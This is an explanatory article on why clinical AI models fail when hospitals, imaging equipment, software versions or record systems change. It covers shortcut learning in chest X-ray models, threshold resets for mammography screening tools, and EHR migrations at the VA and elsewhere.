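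The same researchers reanalyzed a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison patients. The model first located the hip joint and then analyzed it at high resolution. It was trained on about twice as many images, and a much higher share of them showed fractures. The Australian data included fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict. Still, a model can evidently learn to detect fractures without relying on the recorded variables.

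Reliance on such variables matters even in a hospital that never changes its equipment. A doctor who reads the score already knows that the patient fell and came through the emergency department. If the model has used the same facts, the doctor may count them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as though the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, slightly lower than the 0.86 for a model that took the overlap into account.

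### Changing how common the disease is

The tests so far look for reliance in a finished model. Varying the training data can show what causes that reliance. Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The column for the hospital alone comes from the formula above.

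| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from the hospital alone | Model, both hospitals pooled | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did as well in Indiana as on the pooled test set. As the difference between their rates grew, the model did better on pooled data and worse in Indiana. The decline in Indiana is less certain than the improvement on pooled data, because the 95% confidence interval for Indiana at the largest difference (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the interval when the rates were equal.

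Janizek and colleagues repeated the experiment using different views instead of different hospitals, with a much larger outside test set from a Boston hospital. Their training sets had 10,000 AP and 10,000 PA images from Stanford, again with pneumonia in 5% of images overall. They also measured how well the view could be predicted from the score. For comparison, the third column gives the figure a perfect pneumonia detector would produce on the training data.

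| Pneumonia in PA relative to AP images | View guessed from the score | The same for a perfect detector | Pneumonia AUROC in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 times | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 10 times | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 100 times | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

When pneumonia was twice as common in one view as in the other, about the difference in the full Stanford collection, the view could already be inferred from the score far better than real differences in disease could explain. When pneumonia was equally common in both views, the view could not be inferred from the score. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model picks up the view because the view predicts the label, and not simply because AP and PA images look different. A hospital that trains its own model can therefore get an early warning by counting cases per machine.

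### Testing at another hospital

External validation can reveal that a model relies on shortcuts nobody thought to test for, but it rarely shows what they are. For example, the pooled model's AUROC fell from 0.931 in internal testing to 0.815 in Indiana. The drop shows that the internal estimate was far too optimistic, but it doesn't prove that the model had learned hospital equipment, as readers often assume. The pooled model still had a higher AUROC in Indiana than either single-hospital model, so pooling did not obviously harm it there.

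The study has other limits, most of which Zech and colleagues acknowledge. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true AUROC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Indiana's patients were all outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai images were portable radiographs of inpatients. At Mount Sinai, software labeled a radiograph positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which helps explain the 34.2% positive rate there. NIH used different software, and people labeled the Indiana images. Because the hospitals, machines, patients and labels all changed together, the external test cannot separate their effects.

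In the same article, Zech and colleagues wrote that a model could learn to treat "portable" as a sign of pneumonia. They did not test this, although the article is often cited for the idea that models do learn it. In *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post from the same year, Zech showed heatmaps in which the word "PORTABLE" and the side markers raised the predicted risk of pneumonia or an enlarged heart. These heatmaps are suggestive, but they cover only a handful of selected images, and the NIH data did not record which radiographs were portable. Heatmaps are also a weak test in general. Janizek and colleagues found that pixels all over the image, including inside the lungs, helped a network identify the view, so a model may rely on the view even when its heatmap is centered on the lungs.

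The blog post also warns that external validation might miss a model's reliance on the machine. Doctors everywhere use portable machines for the sickest patients, so a model that raises its score for portable images might do well at one outside hospital after another without examining the lungs properly. To catch this, the hospital must also split the external results by machine.

Later external tests have given mixed results. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) used 420 NIH radiographs to test eight models trained on Stanford images. The test covered five findings, which did not include pneumonia. On average, none of the models did significantly worse than radiologists, and five of the models did significantly better. The researchers suggest that larger and better training datasets may explain the difference from the 2018 result.

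Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found much larger losses. They trained seven types of network on each of four public collections and tested them on the other three. One network trained on NIH images had an average AUROC of 0.921 on new NIH images, but 0.723 in Spain, 0.652 in Boston and 0.516 at Stanford. All the images were PA, so differences between AP and PA views cannot explain these losses, and restricting a model to one view is not enough to make it work at other hospitals. The Stanford result is close to chance, which is surprising because Janizek and colleagues' pneumonia model still reached 0.703 when moved from Stanford to Boston. The way the images were selected and prepared may therefore account for part of the fall.

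### Training on one type of radiograph and testing on the other

The most direct experiment would be to image the same patients on both fixed and portable machines. The next most direct would be to train one model on fixed radiographs and another on the same number of portable ones, then test each on both kinds. If only the model trained on fixed radiographs did badly on portable ones, the problem would be unfamiliar data, which more training could solve. If both models did badly on portable radiographs, the images would be harder to interpret or the patients harder to diagnose.

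Published examples of the full experiment are hard to find. *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays* (2018) comes closest and reports separate models for each view. The PA model had an average AUROC of 0.702 and the AP model 0.655. The AP model was trained on AP images, so unfamiliarity with the view cannot fully explain its lower score. However, the comparison did not control for differences between patients, and the AP images typically came from intensive care.

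Some developers leave portable radiographs out of training, which keeps the model from learning to use the view as a shortcut. *Application of deep learning methods* describes a 2026 pneumonia model from a Turkish hospital that was trained only on 500 upright PA radiographs. This approach doesn't show how the model would handle a portable image. *A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR* (2021) describes a safeguard, a separate program that rejects any incoming image it judges not to be a PA radiograph. The program scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both PA images wrongly rejected and other images wrongly accepted. However, the images it learned to reject included side views and other body parts, which are easier to recognize than AP chest radiographs. A hospital should therefore test such a filter on its own portable images.

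### Commercial tools on portable radiographs

*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial tools, labelled A and B, at a university hospital in Ankara. The study used 1,378 PA and 329 portable AP radiographs from patients who had a CT scan within two weeks, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. A finding counted if the CT scan confirmed it and radiologists could see it on the radiograph.

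| | Tool | PA | Portable AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity for airspace disease (fluid, infection or collapse in the lung) | A | 94.8% | 82.1% |
| | B | 94.4% | 86.1% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | A | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| | B | 72.3% | 44.7% |

Both tools raised more false alarms for airspace disease on portable radiographs. For pleural effusion, tool B missed more than half of the visible cases on portable images, while tool A did almost as well on portable images as on PA images. A hospital choosing by overall accuracy for effusion on PA images would have picked tool B (89.6% against 86.8%), but tool A was clearly more accurate on portable images (78.0% against 66.8%).

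In *Novel Artificial Intelligence Chest X-ray Diagnostics*, Bosbach, Schoeni and colleagues compared two products, Rayvolve and ChestView, on 204 standing, 63 supine and 12 sitting patients at a Swiss university hospital. They report better agreement with radiologists for standing patients. Subtracting the standing patients from the totals gives figures for the other 75, and the difference between the two groups varies by finding.

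| Finding | Tool | Sensitivity, standing | Specificity, standing | Sensitivity, supine or sitting | Specificity, supine or sitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Rayvolve | 91% | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | Rayvolve | 91% | 87% | 74% | 85% |
| Pleural effusion | ChestView | 77% | 97% | 67% | 94% |
| Consolidation | Rayvolve | 67% | 74% | 92% | 56% |
| Consolidation | ChestView | 57% | 87% | 72% | 69% |

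For consolidation, an area where fluid or other material has replaced the air in the lung, both tools detected more cases in supine and sitting patients and also produced more false alarms. Both increases would be expected when scores rise for a whole group and the threshold stays the same.

These figures measure agreement with radiologists' reports, not accuracy. The radiologists could see the tools' output while they wrote, which may have increased agreement. They also had a side view of every standing patient, so their reports on those patients were probably more reliable. The numbers are also small. The radiologists considered heart size normal in only 17 of the 75 supine or sitting patients.

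### The model, the image or the patient

Lower accuracy on portable radiographs can mean that the model has learned the wrong thing, that the images contain less information, or that sicker patients are harder to diagnose. Comparing two tools on the same images helps distinguish these explanations, because both tools see the same patients and images. In Ankara, tool B's sensitivity for effusion fell by 28 percentage points on portable radiographs and tool A's by 3, so the portable images must have contained enough information to find most of the effusions that B missed. The study had also excluded effusions that radiologists could not see. B's lower sensitivity was therefore mostly due to the tool or its settings.

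The extra false alarms for airspace disease are harder to explain because both tools produced them. The cause could be the images, the patients, or a weakness the two models share. Comparing the models with radiologists can help. In Rajpurkar and colleagues' study, the models' score for detecting enlarged hearts fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at NIH, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Radiologists' scores also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492, which suggests that the NIH cases were harder and that the models had not simply failed to adapt. A hospital could make the same comparison for portable radiographs by having radiologists read a sample without seeing the model's output, then checking both sets of readings against CT.

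A large collection of X-rays is not enough to settle the question. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analyzed 112,104 NIH radiographs and found that, after adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a consolidation label were 3.3 times as high for AP images as for PA images, while the odds of an enlarged-heart label were only 1.2 times as high. The collection does not record how ill the patients were, and its labels come from radiologists' reports, so these ratios combine the effects of disease, the image itself and reporting habits. Yayan concludes that separating these effects would require AP and PA images of the same patients.

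A model can have good reason to use the view. Radiologists judge heart size more cautiously on an AP image because it magnifies the heart, and a good model should do something similar. *CARE-X* (2026) describes a model with separate AP and PA thresholds for an enlarged heart and a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs. Its developers ran it once with the view inferred from the image and once with the true view supplied, to measure how mistakes about the view affect the diagnosis. Using the view to correct for magnification is sound because the geometry is the same at every hospital. But a model that uses the view to guess how sick a patient is relies on which patients get portable radiographs, and that can change with a new machine or ward policy.

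Tool B might not need retraining to catch the effusions it missed. If it still ranks portable radiographs correctly but gives them all lower scores, a lower threshold for those radiographs would catch many of the missed effusions. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues could not check this because the two tools did not both provide probability scores or adjustable thresholds. A hospital should ask for both before buying a tool.

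## Resetting the decision threshold after new imaging equipment or software

If a hospital upgrades a machine but keeps seeing the same kind of patients, a sudden change in a model's scores most likely comes from the machine. The clearest examples come from breast screening. A screening service images thousands of mostly healthy women a year and recalls a small, fairly steady share of them for further tests, so a change in the scores is soon noticeable. The usual fix is to set a new decision threshold, which takes little work but is easy to get wrong.

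### A software upgrade in Grampian

Mia, a commercial model from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, gives each woman's four mammograms a score from 0 to 1. Researchers in north-east Scotland ran it on stored images of 55,916 women whom NHS Grampian had screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic machine that Grampian used, the Selenia Dimensions. At the preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the service had recalled. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was too low for these images.

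Kheiron then used a sample of Grampian images to set a local threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted recalls by month, they also found that the recall rate had jumped on four of the five machines, at a different time on each. The image headers showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new one, even though Mia itself had not changed.

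This is unusually good evidence because the machines were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the women attending would not have coincided with each machine's upgrade. The first human reader's monthly recall rate also stayed in a similar range, from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

In the end, Kheiron set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The table gives results for the 45,444 screens that Kheiron did not use to set the thresholds.

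| | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 of 303 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 of 303 |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 of 303 |

The new thresholds would have spared 16,033 women a recall and missed 21 more cancers, or about one additional missed cancer for every 760 recalls avoided. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. A model that flags 13% of women at random would flag about 18 of them, so Mia did better than chance. But a flag doesn't guarantee that follow-up tests would have found the cancer. In 17 of the 47 cases, radiologists reviewing the images afterward could see no lesion.

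Even after the reset, Mia's recall rate was above the UK's 9% limit for double reading, in which two people read each mammogram. Kheiron recommends using Mia together with human readers. NHS Grampian later used version 3 this way in routine screening of 10,889 women. Times Higher Education reported the result under the title *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. A poor result with a preset threshold is therefore no reason to give up on a product, although the newer version may account for some of the improvement.

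### How a small shift in scores triples recalls

Suppose healthy women's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 recalls 5% of these women. If an upgrade adds 0.6 to every score, the same threshold recalls about 15% of them, as if it had been lowered to 1.045 before the upgrade.

To include cancers, suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have one and that their scores have the same spread but a mean of 2.5.

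| Change to every score | Healthy women recalled | Cancers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 496 (5.0%) | 64 of 80 | 0.96 |
| +0.6 | 1,468 (14.8%) | 74 of 80 | 0.96 |
| −0.6 | 123 (1.2%) | 48 of 80 | 0.96 |

The AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores does not change. Pooling images from before and after the upgrade would hardly reveal the problem. With half the women in each period, the AUROC would fall only from 0.962 to 0.955. Raising the threshold by 0.6, to 2.245, would exactly cancel the upward shift in scores.

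The downward shift is more dangerous than the upward one. Staff notice within weeks if recalls triple, but few people complain when recalls fall. Here the model misses 16 more cancers, some of which may not be found for years.

### Newer machines, and a quiet failure

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a similar problem when they tested a Google model on mammograms from five English screening services. The model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine Grampian used, and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia. Mia's earlier calibration had included the Lorad Selenia but not the Dimensions. Two models from different companies recalled too many women on the same newer machine, which suggests that something in its images is the cause.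 The Google comparison is weaker than Grampian's because different women were imaged on the two machines.

In the winter of 2023–24, Kelly and colleagues also ran the model silently at two London services, with 9,266 women. They had set its thresholds on images from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the model's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team wanted the model's rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the human's, so they reset the thresholds. In the second period, the model's rates were 6.7% and 10.0%, against 4.7% for the human at both services. This met the target at one service, but at the other the model was still 5.3 points above the human. The AUROC was 0.98 both on the old images and in the silent run. The machines, the women and the readers' habits had all changed since the old images were taken, so new equipment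 was probably only part of the reason the model's recall rates were too high.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran the commercial model ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program that used three makes of machine. They first chose the single threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which was 23 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then used the same criterion to choose a separate threshold for each machine.

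| Machine | Women flagged at 23 | Screen-detected cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Women flagged | Screen-detected cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mammomat Inspiration | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE Senographe Pristina | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips MicroDose L50 | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |

At the common threshold, the model missed 12 of the 33 cancers imaged on the Philips machine. Its flag rate there still looked the best of the three machines, because 5.0% is close to the share of women human readers recall. Differences between the women don't seem to explain the low scores, which remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. They suspect that the model was trained on too few Philips images. The model's manufacturer told them that most of the training images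 came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

The figures for the separate thresholds are probably a little optimistic, because the thresholds were set and tested on the same data. There were too few cancers to use a separate half of the data for each step.

### Why a study of four manufacturers found no problem

The largest test of Mia across different machines seems to contradict this. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) simulated replacing the second human reader with Mia on 275,900 screening cases from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto machines in England and Hungary. For every manufacturer, double reading with Mia was at least non-inferior to double reading by two humans on recall rate, cancer detection, sensitivity, specificity and the share of recalled women who had cancer.

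The study used Mia 2.0, almost the same version as the 2.0.1 used by the Grampian researchers, who cite an earlier version of the study as the source of their preset threshold. Yet Mia on its own correctly cleared 89.2% of women without cancer on Hologic images from Leeds, and only 52.7% in Grampian.

The most likely explanation is that "Hologic" covers several machines. The Leeds images date from 2009 to 2019, and the article doesn't list the models or software versions that produced them. Each manufacturer's images came from a single screening center, and the results are averages over up to ten years, which would hide the effect of an upgrade during that time. A hospital that sees "validated on Hologic" in a brochure should ask which model and software version were used.

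The main result also measures Mia and human readers together, which hides much of the threshold's effect. When Mia and the first reader disagreed, the simulation used the human readers' original decision, so a false alarm from Mia mostly added work without adding a recall. Disagreements rose from 3.3% of cases to 12.3%, while the recall rate in the English centers stayed at 3.8%. In Grampian, with the preset threshold, Mia and the first reader would have disagreed on at least 43% of women. The final recall rate might still have looked acceptable, but the service would have needed someone to settle all those cases. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* similarly concludes from later studies that whether AI raises or lowers recall seems to depend on the threshold and on how disagreements are settled, rather than on the algorithm.

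Non-inferiority is a modest standard because it allows some drop in performance. Sharma and colleagues set the margin at 10% in relative terms, so Mia passed on Hologic images even though sensitivity fell from 87.1% with two human readers to 84.8% with Mia as one of the two readers.

Kheiron employed eight of the study's authors, had employed three more at the time of the research, and paid for everything except the UK part, which was publicly funded. An outside company did the main statistical analysis. In Grampian, Kheiron ran the model and set the thresholds, and two of its employees were among the authors, but academic researchers held the outcome data and did the evaluation, so the Grampian figures are somewhat more independent. The two results are compatible in any case, because Mia can work well on four manufacturers' machines with a suitable threshold and still fail on another machine,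 or on one of the same machines after an upgrade.

### Setting a new threshold

The steps below combine what these teams did with checks that their results suggest.

1. Group the scores by machine and software version, using the image headers. Grampian's single local threshold was too high for the old software and too low for the new.
2. Check whether the patients have changed. Compare age, the share of women attending for the first time, and the human readers' recall rate before and after the upgrade.
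3. Decide on the target before looking at the new results, for example the sensitivity the model had before, with an upper limit on recalls.
4. Set a provisional threshold from the scores alone. If the model used to recall 5% of women, find the score that 5% of women exceed on the new equipment.
5. Test that threshold, and the AUROC, on images from the new equipment whose diagnosis is known.
6. Confirm the result on images that played no part in setting the threshold, and check again when interval cancers become known.

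Human readers are a useful but imperfect comparison in step 2, because new equipment can change their behavior too. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* reports that an Australian program's overall recall rate barely changed after the switch, from 58.6 to 59.8 per 1,000 screens. However, the rate rose from 102 to 130 for first screens and fell from 51.4 to 48.6 for later screens. A hospital should therefore compare first and later screens separately.

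Step 4 needs no diagnoses and few images. A threshold set on 500 women to recall 5% will probably recall between 3% and 7%. With 2,000 women, the range narrows to 4% to 6%. Roschewitz and colleagues, several of them at Kheiron, automated a more thorough version of this step. Their method replaces each score from the new machine with the score at the same percentile on the old one, so the threshold can stay the same. In their tests, images from 250 women on the new machine were enough to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

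Matching a model's scores on new equipment to their old distribution helped much more on some machines than others. A research model's threshold was set on Hologic images, and its performance was measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Matching raised this figure from 0.30 to 0.65 on IMS Giotto images but made almost no difference on Siemens and GE images. The method assumes that disease is about as common as before and that the model still ranks patients equally well. If more of the patients are sick, it will wrongly lower their scores to match the old distribution.

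Step 5 is harder because cancers are rare, with only about four among 500 screened women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. At about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that is 19,000 to 25,000 examinations, more than a year's screening in Grampian. Kheiron had too few cancers from the upgraded machines, so the researchers supplied 35 more. With 35 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90% could be off by about 10 percentage points either way.

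After a software upgrade, a hospital that has kept its raw exposures can reprocess those from past cancer cases to reset the threshold, instead of waiting for new cases. This doesn't work for a new detector, which would have recorded the exposures differently.

The recall rate can return to its old value after step 4 even though the model misses more cancers than before. Suppose that in the earlier example the upgrade adds 0.6 to the scores of healthy women but only 0.1 to those of women with cancer. A threshold of 2.245 brings recalls among healthy women back to 5%, but the model now flags 51 of the 80 cancers instead of 64, so it misses 13 more. A hospital could detect this problem from the AUROC, which falls from 0.96 to 0.92, but only if it has enough diagnosed cases to measure it.

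Some hospitals cannot carry out these steps alone. Not every product lets the user change the threshold, and the Grampian researchers doubt that many centers have the data or expertise to reset it well. They suggest a national validation framework with representative data. Until one exists, a purchase contract should specify who resets the threshold after an upgrade, how quickly, and using whose data.

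### When a new threshold is not enough

Changing the threshold cannot help a model that can no longer process the image correctly. An eye-scan model from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London is an extreme case. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes its two networks. The first turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of tissue types. The second uses the map to recommend one of four levels of referral urgency.

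The model chose the wrong level for 55 of 997 patients (5.5%) scanned on the Topcon machines that supplied the training data, and for 46.6% of 116 other patients scanned on a Heidelberg Spectralis machine. On the Spectralis scans, the first network mislabelled structures that looked different from those in its training data as extra layers of the retina, so the second network received an incorrect map.

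De Fauw and colleagues retrained only the first network, adding 152 Spectralis scans on which people had outlined the tissues in a few slices. They did not retrain the second network, which had learned from 14,884 scans with known referral decisions. Collecting that many again would have been far more work. The error rate on the Spectralis scans fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%, so the model may not be any better on the Spectralis than on the original machine, but the retraining clearly worked. On a third machine, a Zeiss Cirrus, the error rate was 16.4% without any retraining and 9.8% after the team added six scans. That test used only 61 scans, so the improvement amounts to about four patients.

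The repair took little work because the part of the model that deals with the machine was separate from the part that deals with the disease. Many imaging models have no such division and compute a score directly from the image. The eye-scan model also contained five separately trained copies of its first network, which produced strikingly different maps of the same eye on the unfamiliar Spectralis scans. A hospital whose model has several such copies can measure how much their outputs differ on the first scans from a new machine, and use this as a warning sign before any patient's diagnosis is known.

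## Tracing how a record-system migration changes a model's inputs

A model that uses health records may have hundreds of inputs, from heart rates to old diagnoses, while an X-ray model usually has only the image. When a hospital moves from one electronic health record (EHR) system to another, each of these inputs can change differently. An EHR migration also changes how doctors and nurses write things down.

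The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is in the middle of a very large record-system migration. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* that the VA had moved 13 medical centers to its new system within six months and planned to move 26 more in 2027. The first six sites had taken from October 2020 to March 2024. The VA has 171 medical centers, according to Leveson and Powell (2025), in *Challenges in Deploying the Oracle Cerner EHR and Potential Paths Forward*, so well over 100 will still be waiting at the end of 2027. A VA press release (2025) gave 2031 as the earliest completion date. The department estimates the cost at $56.5 billion, which auditors cannot yet verify, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*.

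Other public health services are also changing record systems. The Indian Health Service has begun to replace its old system, starting with its Lawton Service Unit (Pennic, 2026, *GDIT Deploys PATH EHR Across Indian Health Service Facilities*). Cook County Health, which serves the Chicago area, will start moving its hospitals, clinics and jail health service to Epic in February 2027 (Pennic, 2026, *Cook County Health to Deploy Epic Enterprise EHR Across Hospitals, Community Clinics*). Migrations are not necessarily becoming more common everywhere, though. *KLAS Releases Global Hospital EHR Market Share 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a market report in which hospitals' purchasing decisions had dropped to a five-year low.

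### What moves and what stays behind

The VA's first migration took place in October 2020 at the Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, Washington. A 2022 GAO audit describes it in detail. The center replaced VistA, the VA's own system, with Millennium from Cerner, now part of Oracle. Cerner also supplied HealtheIntent, which combines data from several sources into one history per patient.

The VA copied 14 kinds of data to HealtheIntent but only six of them to Millennium: problem lists, allergies, outpatient medications, procedures, immunizations and demographics. Laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses from past visits and radiology reports went only to HealtheIntent. On the first day, a model connected only to Millennium would therefore have had no earlier blood results from VistA, though clinicians could still look them up.

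The VA also transferred to Millennium only the data of active patients of the Spokane center, and only the fields and date ranges that its clinical advisers considered most relevant. After the first transfer, clinicians had to review later updates from VistA and add them to a patient's Millennium record by hand. Two patients with the same history could therefore have different Millennium records if a clinician had added the updates for only one of them.

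Models that run outside the record system can also lose their data. The VA had long copied VistA data to a central warehouse that supplied its reporting tools, some of which identify patients at risk of suicide or hospitalization. Data entered in the new system would not flow to the warehouse automatically. The VA estimated in 2019 that the migration would affect about 80% of its reporting capabilities, and planned to rebuild or preserve the critical ones.

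Partial transfers also happen outside the VA. Huang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Transitions from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, note that some health systems convert only key data and keep the old system for looking up the rest. The longer the old system will remain available, the less they may choose to convert. This can work for doctors, who can open both systems, but a model has access to the old one only if engineers connect it.

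*Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic* (Moloney and Sundareswaran, 2026) follows a much smaller move, by 11 family doctors with about 13,000 patients in Ontario. From a fixed time in the fall of 2024, staff could read the old system but no longer add to it. They had to start using the new one while much of the patients' history was still missing, a period they called the "gray zone". Demographics, appointments and documents had priority, and billing data came later. During such a period, a model's score for a patient can change from one week to the next only because more of the patient's history has been transferred. The clinic also handled some laboratory results by fax at first. A faxed page doesn't fill in a laboratory field, so a model would have missed those results unless someone typed them in.

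### How experts match the fields

The mapping is a table that matches fields and codes in the new system to those in the old. At the VA, clinical and technical experts first identified the fields in the new system that needed data, then looked for their equivalents in VistA. This order suits the people who will use the new screens, but it can leave out an input that only a model needs, because no field in the new system requires it.

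Software then converts the data. At the VA, it translated some entries into standard terminologies and removed duplicates, such as the same allergy recorded by several hospitals. Removing duplicates makes the chart cleaner, but a model that counts entries would get a lower number for the same patient.

A mapping that works at one hospital may not work at the next. According to Leveson and Powell, local customization had produced about 130 versions of VistA. After the VA paused its rollout in 2023, an audit found a 39% defect rate in the new system's clinical data dictionary, the hierarchy that organizes its codes. Leveson and Powell warn that such defects can lead to lost or missing data. The 39% figure counts faults in the dictionary, not wrong values in patients' charts, and it predates the 2026 rollout. Internal reports suggested that error rates were falling, but the defects were still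 producing new "orphan" codes.

Testing before a migration may not show whether the data are good enough. The VA checked that migrated data matched the expected results, but it had not set measurable goals for data quality. GAO reports that clinicians later had trouble with the accessibility, accuracy and appropriateness of the data.

### New codes and units

Record systems store each kind of measurement under an item code. When the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced CareVue with MetaVision in its intensive care units in 2008, the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) found in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* that none of the raw item codes from CareVue remained in use under MetaVision. A model that takes heart rate from code 211 receives no values after the switch, even though a nurse can still see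 the heart rate on the screen.

The models built by Nestor and colleagues received three inputs for each measurement: the latest value, whether staff had measured it in that hour, and the time since the last measurement. Losing a measurement's code therefore corrupts all three inputs, and the last two can matter as much as the value.

A new system can also use several codes for what a model treats as one measurement. MetaVision has separate codes for glucose from a finger stick, from serum and from whole blood. If the mapping includes only the serum code, a patient whom nurses test by finger stick will appear untested. Nestor and colleagues had experts combine such codes, which reduced 181 measurements to 68 clinical groups. Combining codes is also a judgment, because it assumes that the different methods give interchangeable results.

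Within each group, they converted values to a common unit. Without this step, a model can misinterpret a correct measurement. Lactate, a common input to models of critical illness, builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A lactate of 36 milligrams per deciliter is the same as 4 millimoles per liter, so a model built for the first unit would treat a seriously raised value in the second as very low. Conversion errors can also affect patients directly. Huang and colleagues mention one that doubled a drug dose.

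### Defaults and missing history

Default values are harder for software to detect than empty fields because they look like real data. When Beth Israel Deaconess prepared to move from its own outpatient record system to Epic, it had to transfer the date by which each patient should return for a colonoscopy. Doctors had often written these recommendations in letters and reports, not in a structured field. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the original plan, more than 70% of the recall intervals would have been placeholders longer than the patient needed. If a cancer-risk model used the interval as an input, a patient whose doctor wanted another examination in three years because of polyps would look like someone with a clean result who could wait ten years.

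The hospital instead used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to extract the intervals from documents on 118,181 patients. This took about nine hours and cost roughly $12,000. On 326 notes that two clinicians had also read, the model scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and wrong intervals. In two of these cases, it supplied an interval although the letter did not recommend a colonoscopy. One of those letters listed follow-up times for other care, including a clinic visit in three months. The extracted intervals were probably far better than the placeholders, but they are still estimates. The team added a comment to each one giving its source so that doctors could check it.

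When a patient's history is missing, the absence of a record looks like the absence of a disease. Suppose a patient's heart failure appears in the diagnoses from old visits, but nobody added it to the problem list. If the hospital transfers only problem lists, as the VA did for Millennium, a model with the input "previous heart failure, yes or no" receives "no" because the diagnosis was not migrated.

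Asking staff to fill the gaps later may not work. Huang and colleagues describe managers who decided not to transfer an allergy list and instead asked clinicians to go through allergies with each patient. Many lists were still out of date after several appointments.

### When and how staff record things

After a migration, clinicians have to unlearn old shortcuts, re-enter histories and rewrite prescriptions. One clinician in Ontario told Moloney and Sundareswaran that tasks that used to take 20 seconds took three minutes. Some staff stayed late to keep up. If they complete their notes in the evening, a model that scores patients at noon will have less data, even if the mapping is accurate.

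A migration can also change what a time stamp means. Suppose the old system stored the time when a nurse drew blood, but the new one stores the time when the laboratory reported the result, an hour later. Nestor and colleagues' models sorted measurements into hourly slots and used the first 24 hours of an intensive care stay. In a model like that, every blood result would move one slot later, and results for blood drawn in the final hour would be left out.

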